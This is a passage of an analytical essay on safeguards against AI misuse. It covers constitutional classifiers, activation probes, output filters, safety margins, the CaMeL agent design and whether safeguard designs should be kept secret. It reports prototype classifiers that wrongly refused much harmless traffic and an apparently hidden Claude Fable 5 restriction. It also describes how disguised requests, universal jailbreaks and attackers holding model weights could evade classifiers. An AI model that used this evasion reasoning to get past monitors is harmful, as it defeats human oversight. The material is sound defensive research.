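The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict for real use. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing power, with better training data and new thresholds, and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computing by 23.7%.

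The 0.38-point figure applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. The same improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic when the researchers used it with the prototype's broader rules. The rate of wrongful refusals from judging content therefore depends heavily on how much content the rules cover.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that covered chemical weapons. The paper was already available and included a set of chemical-weapons rules, so participants could learn more about the design than the first testers had been told, although it withheld some details for security. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, and one of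 them had a universal jailbreak.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal without expertise could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in a real service it could update them as attacks came in. Even so, the result shows that skilled people with a good description of the system can break it.

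Sharma and colleagues argue that partial answers are much less dangerous, because making a weapon takes many steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers about all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The argument is a good one for narrow jailbreaks but fails for universal ones. A universal technique that works on one step will probably work on the others, so the chances are not independent.

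### Reading the prompt and reply together

When separate classifiers check prompts and replies, the output classifier scores the reply without the prompt. An attacker can therefore make a harmful reply look innocent by spreading the request over harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to answer in a code that makes sense only alongside the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that scores the reply together with the prompt.

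Disguising a request to get past a filter can make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science with four choices per question. Under two such attacks, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%; guessing would score 25%. An attacker who uses the first disguise gets past the filter but receives answers that are barely better than guesses. The difference between the two scores is bad for defenders, though, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

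A classifier that reads both sides costs more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. If h is the list of activations at a token, the probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(W·h + b),

where training sets the weights W and the number b, and σ converts any number into a probability. The model has already computed h, so the probe adds almost no work. In an example with public models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion.

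During training, the researchers averaged the probe's raw score z = W·h + b over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The two scores are then combined:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

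| System | Relative computing cost | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. Its refusal rate, 0.05% of traffic, is also low enough for ordinary use. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, that rate would mean at most about five wrongly blocked prompts per attack, compared with 105 in the example at the start.

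In the newer comparison, the version with separate classifiers refused only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two versions before it. The new design therefore doesn't explain most of the drop in refusals from the 0.38% reported in 2025.

The evidence for greater security is also weaker than it appears in the table. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The four systems also protected different models, and the questions and prizes changed over time.

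Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They also found none in the version with a small and a large classifier, but experts working outside the prize program found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and it is a good reason to be cautious about the result for the final system.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can more easily change what a model writes than how it represents a request internally. That is plausible, but part of the protection probably comes from attackers not having the model's weights. An attacker with the weights could compute the probe's score for any prompt and search for one that scores low. The tests described here don't show how well the probe would hold up against such an attacker, so it has not passed Kerckhoffs's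 test in full.

### Checking what the model produces

A simpler way to judge content is to check only the reply. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) compared this method, using Meta's public safety classifier Llama Guard 3, with perplexity filtering on 13 open models and 520 harmful requests. They added three kinds of text to the requests and made eight attempts at each one. The table shows how often at least one of the eight attempts succeeded.

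| Added text | No filter | Perplexity filter | Output filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% | At most 6.1% |
| GCG suffixes | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% | At most 1.0% |
| Ordinary-looking text | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% | 16.6–17.5% |

Making the added text look ordinary helped attackers greatly against the perplexity filter but not against the output filter, which blocked 52% to 56% of replies regardless of which text they added. An attacker who knows that the output filter checks replies therefore has no reason to make the prompt look natural.

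The ordinary-looking text still did best, with about twice the success rate of the GCG suffixes. Li and Liu attribute this to variety, since the eight texts tended to fail on different requests, and where one failed, another often worked. The filter also helped less than average on Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that best resisted the attacks without a filter. On that model, the filter reduced the success rate of the ordinary-looking text only from 37.9% to 30.4%.

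The results show that evading a perplexity filter doesn't help an attacker get past a filter that reads replies. They don't show how well the output filter would do against an attack adapted to it, because nobody in this experiment tried one. Such an attack would probably ask for a disguised reply, which output filters can miss, and that weakness led Anthropic to read both sides of the conversation.

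Output filters also need careful engineering. In the 2025 tests of the prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Investigators found that the classifier had flagged the replies correctly, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. Even without such an error, a system must either make users wait for the full check or show them text that it can't take back if the filter later flags the reply.

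### A margin around the harmful requests

An attacker who knows a filter's threshold can try to disguise a harmful request just enough to get it through. A safety margin moves the threshold into the range that the developer considers probably harmless, so even an attacker who knows the threshold needs a stronger disguise. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 and harmful ones normally score 70 or more. If the threshold is 70, a request that would normally score 80 gets through with a disguise that lowers its score by 20. If the threshold is 40, the disguised request scores 60 and the classifier still blocks it.

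The margin also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. A disguise that lowers scores by 45 still defeats it, so the margin helps against small weaknesses in the classifier but not against a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic has published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 use, with many examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
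| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

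An attacker who reads this list learns what the filter is meant to block but still can't get ransomware by asking for something else. The list is more useful for finding borderline tasks that slightly help an attack.

The second row shows a limit of judging requests by their content. A security firm testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may send the same request and need the same answer. Anthropic says the two cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A filter can't tell them apart from the text if the criminal claims to be authorized. Access controls could help more here than a better classifier.

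The bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026 tested the margin. Anthropic says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also produced code to demonstrate a flaw, but so could every other model in Anthropic's comparison, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the margin worked, because the technique got past the classifier but reached nothing especially dangerous. Anthropic built the margin, so its account is not independent, but researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and also considered them very strong.

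### Retraining after a bypass

Anthropic's reported block rate of over 99% for its retrained classifier comes from a static test. It shows that the company closed a known gap, but not that the next attacker will have a harder time finding another.

Retraining is a way to recover after disclosure. It can limit how long a bypass works, which matters most for a universal jailbreak. But a developer can retrain only after learning about the bypass, and each retraining may make the filter flag more harmless prompts, as it did with this filter.

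It would be expensive to retrain after every minor bypass, so Anthropic has proposed a scale for deciding which ones are urgent. It rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 based on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easy is it to find or obtain?

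A jailbreak's severity depends on when it is assessed. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before then, no other tool could find the flaw, so the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate zero.

Later versions of Fable suggest that a developer can recover some of the lost usefulness. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards already use a two-stage design like the one described above, screening the model's activations and then applying a classifier, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Fable 5.1 has greater cyber capabilities, and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for it. The updated safeguards still caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they blocked requests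 more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. If both claims are right, the classifier has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because narrowing the margin alone would also have let more attacks through. Showing that the safeguards are equally strong is much harder than counting blocked requests, and would require adaptive tests of both versions with similar effort.

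Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August 2026 but still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The safety margin therefore still blocks harmless work by researchers in those fields, but no longer affects most other biologists.

### Limiting what a missed prompt can do

The safeguards discussed so far all try to recognize something harmful. Developers of AI agents can instead assume that some malicious text will get through and limit what it can make an agent do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system built on this principle.

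Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the person named in some meeting notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do next, so an instruction hidden in the notes can change its plan. CaMeL divides the work:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, fetch the report, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
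3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks these records against security rules. It might refuse to send a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted source, or ask the user first.

An attacker who controls the notes can supply a false address but can't add a step such as deleting files, because the model that writes the program never reads the notes. The rules in the fourth step deal with the false address. Both protections hold even if the attacker has the full source code and the weights of both models. Of these safeguards, this one comes closest to Kerckhoffs's principle, and it needs no secret key.

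CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It kept about nine-tenths of the agent's usefulness, whereas PIGuard kept about half in the tests described earlier. The two experiments used different setups, so the comparison with PIGuard is rough.

CaMeL's guarantee covers only actions and depends on the rules. If the rules allow an assistant to e-mail anyone, CaMeL will let it e-mail an attacker's address. Someone has to write the rules for each tool and keep them up to date, and users who get too many requests for approval may start approving everything. Malicious notes can still produce a false summary, because that requires no forbidden action. Some tasks also don't fit the design, because an agent can't plan every step in advance if the next step depends on instructions in a document.

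*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the idea into the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle.

| Pattern | How it limits untrusted text | What the agent gives up |
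|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Responding to what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Combining details freely across documents |
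| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text, and the one that reads it has no tools | Decisions based directly on the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Tasks whose steps aren't known in advance |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Answers that depend on the exact prompt |

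The paper works through ten example applications, such as a customer service assistant and a software engineering agent. It argues from the structure of each design and gives no measured success rates, so CaMeL still provides the best evidence on usefulness. The patterns differ greatly in what they protect. For example, a fixed plan stops a malicious e-mail from adding a payment but not from changing the contents of a message the agent was already going to send.

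These designs work against prompt injection because the user and the attacker are different people, and the software can tell their texts apart by where they came from. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so CaMeL would treat the harmful request as the trusted command and carry it out, and there may be no later action to block. Context minimization can weaken some attacks by users because their text is removed before the model writes its answer, but it suits only assistants with narrow tasks, so a general-purpose chatbot still has to judge content.

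### When layers help

Developers usually combine several of these safeguards. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If filter A misses a share a of attacks, the share that gets past both filters is

a × Pr(B misses an attack | A missed it).

Suppose each filter misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent.

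| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 5% | 1% |
| Block if either filter flags | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both flag | 9.75% | 0.01% |

With one filter, an attacker needs 14 independent attempts for a better than even chance of success. Adding a second filter that can also block, and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, raises that number to 277. Needing about 20 times as many attempts could matter a great deal if the operator also bans accounts. If both filters make the same mistakes, the attacker still needs only 14 attempts.

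This may be why the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues still succeeded against several detectors used together. The three detectors with public designs are all small language models fine-tuned on similar kinds of examples, so they are likely to miss the same attacks. The paper shows that adding more filters of the same kind is not a solution, but it gives no success rate for the combinations, so it's unclear how much extra work they caused attackers.

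Filters work better together when they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from attack tests and found that a probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which somewhat inflates the results, but averaging the two scores worked nearly as well.

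Checking the reply as well as the prompt also helped in the 2025 study. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different setups. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier let through. However, the replayed prompts were not adapted to each setup, and an attacker who knew about both classifiers would look for prompts that defeat them together.

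In Li and Liu's experiment, the perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 8.5% to 1.0% or less, but it added almost nothing to the output filter against ordinary-looking text. A filter that takes so little compute can still be worth having because it rules out one family of automated attacks, but it shouldn't count as a second line of defense against an informed attacker.

Anthropic has also added a check that runs after the model replies. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask the model to assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. At a false positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show that the check catches what that classifier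 misses. However, the researchers also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The check is not fully independent, because the same model reads the same conversation, and a prompt that misled it the first time might also affect its assessment.

Layers that don't try to recognize attacks are the most independent. CaMeL's rules still apply to an injection that every detector missed, and an attacker can't weaken them by rewording the injection. A chatbot's answers have no equally independent layer, because every available check depends on a model's judgment of what a text means.

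| Property | Evidence | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content by written rules | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests; a public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours | 0.38 points more refusals and 23.7% more computing in the 2025 version | Disguised answers, and requests whose danger depends on who is asking |
| Reads prompt, reply and activations together | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | About 1% more computing; 0.05% of traffic refused | No reported test against an attacker with the weights; experts broke an earlier version |
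| Checks the reply | Eight-attempt success fell from 54–77% to 6–18% | Delay, or partial answers that the user has already read | Coded replies; the attacks were not adapted to the filter |
| Leaves a safety margin | The June 2026 bypass reached only low-risk tasks, by Anthropic's account | Many harmless requests blocked | A disguise strong enough to cross the whole margin |
| Retrains after a bypass | More than 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked | More false positives in coding and debugging | New techniques, and any use before the developer learns of the bypass |
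| Separates commands from data | CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee, against 84% with no defense | Fewer tasks completed, and rules to write and maintain | Jailbreaks, false summaries and badly written rules |
| Combines different kinds of check | Success fell from 14% to 2% to 0.5% as classifiers were added | More computing, and usually more false positives | Attacks that defeat all the layers at once |

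## What hiding a safeguard gains and costs

Disclosure gives an attacker some advantage even against the safeguards that withstand it best. Anthropic's probe, for example, has no reported test against an attacker who has the model's weights. A developer who can't remove that advantage may prefer to withhold the information. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security shouldn't depend on a hidden design, but hiding the design might still be worthwhile as an extra layer of protection.

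### The case for openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply lessons from computer security to AI. They accept that secrecy can help if a developer has also built the best available defenses, because attackers then have to work out what they face before they can look for a weakness. But relying on secrecy is dangerous, because designers may feel safer than they are and outsiders who might have found their mistakes can't look for them. Hall and colleagues call the alternative "security by transparency", a general approach that doesn't require publishing every detail.

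DataSentinel shows how outside testing can expose a filter's weaknesses. Its developers had published the detector, so Choudhary and colleagues could run it themselves and find the attack that defeated it. If a company had built the same filter privately, it might still believe its own test results.

Hall and colleagues describe a similar history for anonymized data. Companies and governments used to treat a dataset as safe to share after removing the names. From about 2000, researchers identified people in published data, including data from AOL and Netflix. Organizations then became more careful, and theorists developed differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on what a dataset can reveal about any one person. The old methods had always been weak, but people took the risk seriously only after seeing successful attacks.

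Openness also lets users contest errors. The day after Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, a writer asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, according to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Whether or not complaints led to the fix, the writer could identify the problem because the product announced the switch.

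Publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone useful will study it. Hall and colleagues note that outsiders need an incentive as well as access, and that many AI products' terms of service forbid or discourage the necessary tests. Prizes can provide the incentive, as they did in Anthropic's tests.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy makes a first attempt harder, stops some casual attackers and gives developers time to repair a flaw. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) reports from interviews with network security experts that knowledge of attacks often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow a script that someone else wrote. If a step fails, they don't know why and can't fix it. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum is in much the same position when a filter blocks it.

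*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* offers firmer evidence. It compared attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. The disclosures were of specific flaws, so the result is more relevant to publishing a working jailbreak than to publishing a filter's general design.

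The attack on MELON is still the best measurement of how much keeping a design secret helps. Secrecy stopped some attacks, but about three in four would still have succeeded against a defender who relied on it.

Filters also have a problem that Hall and colleagues think has no good parallel in ordinary security. Many AI systems measure a stand-in for the real goal, and disclosing the measure makes it easier to game. Perplexity is an extreme case, since an attacker can lower it without changing what the prompt asks for. This is a serious reason to hide a measure, and also a reason to choose a better one.

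### Swire's model: when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor and former privacy official in the Clinton administration, argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that whether disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. He concludes that the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" and the military slogan "loose lips sink ships" are each right under different conditions.

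| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the information is already widely known | Open source: outsiders help to improve the system |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it and try to keep it from attackers |

Swire uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why computer security often differs from military security. The pit works well against the first intruder, who doesn't know it is there. Later intruders walk around it, especially if the first one survives and tells them. Swire calls a defense "unique" to the extent that each attack on it resembles a first attack, and secrecy is useful when uniqueness is high.

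Secrecy can offer little protection against an attacker who can try many times. Suppose it halves the chance of success on each independent attempt, from 10% to 5%. This halves the risk from someone who can try only once, but if they can try 100 times, their chance of at least one success falls only from 99.997% to 99.4%. Attackers who learn from their failures would do better still.

Uniqueness depends on how well the defense works the first time, how often attackers can try, what they learn, whether they share it, and how quickly the defender changes the defense. The next table applies these factors to three systems. The "closed agent" is a company's internal assistant, which outsiders can reach only by planting text in something it reads, such as an email.

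| Factor | Public chatbot | Closed agent | Open-weight filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | Secrecy may stop copied or careless attacks | Secrecy helps most, because the attacker may not know the agent's tools or checks | Secrecy hardly helps, because the attacker can rehearse in private |
| Number of attempts | Many, until the operator bans the accounts | Few, if each needs a new e-mail that someone might notice | Unlimited |
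| Learning | At least a refusal or an answer each time | Often nothing, unless the agent replies or visibly acts | The exact score |
| Sharing | One prompt may work for every user | Less useful if each company sets up its agent differently | An attack works on every copy with the same settings |
| Changing the defense | One update protects everyone | The company can change its own rules and tools | Old copies remain in use |

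On these factors, secrecy is valuable for the closed agent, delays attacks on the chatbot for a while and does almost nothing for the open-weight filter. People in Nasr and colleagues' competition beat hidden defenses on agents, but they could watch the agent at work, which an outsider who emails a company usually can't. If many companies buy the same agent from one supplier, however, an attacker can buy a copy and practice on it. The column for the open-weight filter then fits the agent better.

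Defenders can also restore uniqueness by changing the defense. Swire suggests filling in old pits and digging new ones at random, or shipping software in many slightly different versions. A company could switch between several classifiers. Switching would help only if the classifiers miss different attacks.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the model but warned that defenders can't easily estimate how much an attacker learns from each attempt. A defender who guesses too low will expect an attack to take weeks when it takes days. Swire agreed that the amount is often hard to estimate. A chatbot's operator can count blocked requests but can't see what an attacker learns from a similar public filter.

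Aitel (2004), a security researcher writing on the Full Disclosure mailing list, objected that "attack" had two meanings. Researchers look for flaws by running a program repeatedly on their own machines, and only later attack somebody else's system. The victim may therefore see only the last of thousands of attempts. Aitel accepted that programs on other people's servers can be an exception, but thought they were rare. Hosted language models have made them much more common, so Swire's emphasis on the number of attempts suits these models better than it suited the software of 2004. Aitel's objection still applies fully to open-weight filters.

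### Anderson's symmetry argument

Openness helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, so its effects might cancel out. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, showed in 2002 that they do under ideal conditions. His paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* starts from a model of how software becomes more reliable as testers find and remove flaws.

Write Eᵢ for the rate at which random testing runs into flaw i. The chance that the flaw is still there after t hours of testing is e^(−Eᵢt), so the rate at which the remaining flaws cause failures is

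failure rate = Σ Eᵢ × e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t.

Testers find the obvious flaws early, and the rarer ones take longer to find. For large systems, the failure rate after testing for time t is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate.

Now suppose the developer closes the system, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If only attackers face this difficulty, the failure rate drops to K/λt. But if the testers face it too, their t hours do the work of only t/λ hours. The rate at which attackers find flaws is then

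(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t,

exactly as in the open system. With K = 2 and 10,000 hours of open testing, for example, attackers find a flaw about once every 5,000 hours. If closing the system makes the work four times harder for everyone, the testing is worth only 2,500 hours and leaves more flaws behind. Attackers take four times as long to find each of them, so they still succeed about once every 5,000 hours.

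Anderson's result that openness makes no difference holds only under ideal conditions. A later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists them. There must be enough flaws for statistics to apply, the flaws must be independent, testers must find them at random, and developers must fix each one immediately. Any difference between open and closed systems in practice must therefore come from a failure of these conditions.

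Learned filters probably have enough flaws, but they don't meet the other conditions. Their flaws aren't independent, because one universal jailbreak can get a whole class of requests past the filter. Anderson describes a similar collapse in the security of the processors that banks used to protect cash machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry took notice of them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the first attack but hadn't made the later ones harder.

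Attackers don't search at random, because they learn from each attempt. They also need only one flaw, while a defender has to remove nearly all of them. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker finds one of them after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the one the attacker will use. Filters for ordinary language may resemble this system, since people can phrase a request in so many ways. More testing, whether open or closed, improves such a filter slowly.

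Fixing a learned filter usually means retraining it, which takes time. Publishing a flaw before the repair therefore gives attackers an advantage that the equation leaves out. The delay is longer for an open-weight filter, because every user has to install the new version. Anderson's proof also assumes that repairs don't bring flaws back, which nobody can promise for a retrained model.

Secrecy also favors hosted filters because the developer has the weights while attackers see only replies, so λ is larger for attackers than for the developer's own testers. Anderson thought this would matter little for commercial software, because a few dozen insiders do far less testing than tens of thousands of outside users. But filter developers can run inexpensive automated attacks on a large scale, with full access to the scores. However, Anderson also found that a vendor's paid testers are often much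 worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. The universal jailbreak that outside experts found in an earlier Anthropic system suggests that automated searches may share their developers' blind spots.

### The invisible safeguards of June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it also tried hiding when a safeguard acts. Anthropic openly sent requests about cybersecurity or biology to another model if they triggered a classifier. But Fable would still answer requests about developing frontier language models, with less effective help, and the original system card said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", as Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The card's examples of such requests were building the systems that prepare a model's initial training, linking many computers to train one model, and designing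 AI chips.

The card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding to the model's internal activations to steer its behavior, or using a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The rate within those organizations could be much higher. If they sent 1% of all requests and received nearly all of the weakened answers, Fable would have weakened about 3% of their answers.

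Anthropic said it restricted this work because it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that a technical barrier would stop the people most willing to break those terms.

Critics objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Understanding AI reports that other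 critics worried academics could no longer trust their own measurements of the model.

Howard and Ball objected partly to the restriction itself, which a visible safeguard would also have enforced. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, considers Anthropic's reasons for the restriction legitimate, even if partly competitive, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. The two issues are still connected, because mixed motives make secrecy harder to defend. Outsiders who suspect a company of protecting its business will want to check that a safeguard is as narrow as the company says, and they can't check one they can't detect.

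Anthropic reversed the decision late on June 10. Flagged requests would now go to Claude Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did, and users would see whenever this happened. The company apologized and called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Two days after the launch, it replaced the description in the system card.

### Why an invisible safeguard can be narrower

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so it could launch quickly, in a statement that Willison reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target and flag very few harmless requests.

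In the earlier example of a safety margin, the developer set the threshold at 40, well below the usual 70 for harmful requests, to catch disguised ones. If attackers can't tell when the filter has acted, they can't easily learn which disguises work, so the developer can move the threshold closer to 70 and leave most of the harmless requests between 40 and 70 alone. If the safeguard is visible, the developer needs the lower threshold again. Anthropic warned that making its safeguard visible would make it easier to work around and give users more false positives while the company improved its classifiers, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026).

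This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because an invisible safeguard still leaves evidence in the quality of the answers. Suppose code from Fable normally works 90% of the time and weakened code works 60% of the time. An attacker could send ten similar requests and suspect weakening if seven or fewer of the answers work. This test would detect the safeguard 83% of the time and raise a false alarm 7% of the time. In this example, hiding the verdict means that each probe takes about ten requests instead of one, and the attacker must also run the code. That would slow an attacker considerably, but a well-funded AI laboratory, the kind of user Anthropic was worried about, could probably afford the extra requests and computing.

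Each mistake harms honest users more when the safeguard is hidden. A user who can see that a request went to a weaker model can rephrase it or use another product, but one who unknowingly receives weakened code may spend a day looking for an error of their own. If a visible filter makes 100 mistakes that each waste a minute and a hidden one makes ten that each waste a day, the hidden filter does far more harm despite being more accurate. Hiding the filter also harms users it never flags, because they can't rule it out as the cause of a poor answer.

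The promise of very few false positives was also hard to check. Anthropic could compare the flagged requests with its rules, but affected users couldn't report mistakes they didn't know about, so the company would have lost one of its best sources of information about the classifier's errors.

### Three things a developer can hide

A developer can hide that a safeguard exists, that it has acted on a particular request, or how it works. People arguing about Fable often confused these. Anthropic had disclosed from the start that the safeguard existed, in a 319-page document where its critics learned about it.

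| | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| That the safeguard exists | Disclosed in the system card | Disclosed in the system card |
| That it has acted | Hidden | Shown to users every time |
| How it works | Partly disclosed: example topics and three methods | Partly disclosed: example topics and the switch to another model |

Hiding a safeguard's existence protects best against a first attack, because the attacker doesn't know to look for it. But it also prevents outsiders from testing the safeguard or objecting to it, and the protection weakens as soon as someone notices or an employee talks. Anthropic gave up some of this protection when it disclosed the safeguard, and the disclosure made the public argument possible. It also gave determined attackers a reason to test for weakened answers.

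Hiding that a safeguard has acted limits what attackers learn from each attempt, which is one of the factors in Swire's model. Of the three, it harms honest users most, because they need this information to correct or avoid a mistake. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't directly apply, because it concerns a system's design and a verdict is part of its output. But Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret still apply, and a hidden verdict meets them poorly because an attacker can infer it from the answers and the developer can't replace it after a leak.

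Hiding how a safeguard works harms honest users less than hiding that it blocked them. They can contest a block without knowing the classifier's weights or threshold, as long as they know that it happened and roughly why. Fable's users now get that information, according to Anthropic's revised system card (2026). Hiding the other details mainly hinders outside researchers, who can't examine the filter closely enough to find its weaknesses before attackers do.

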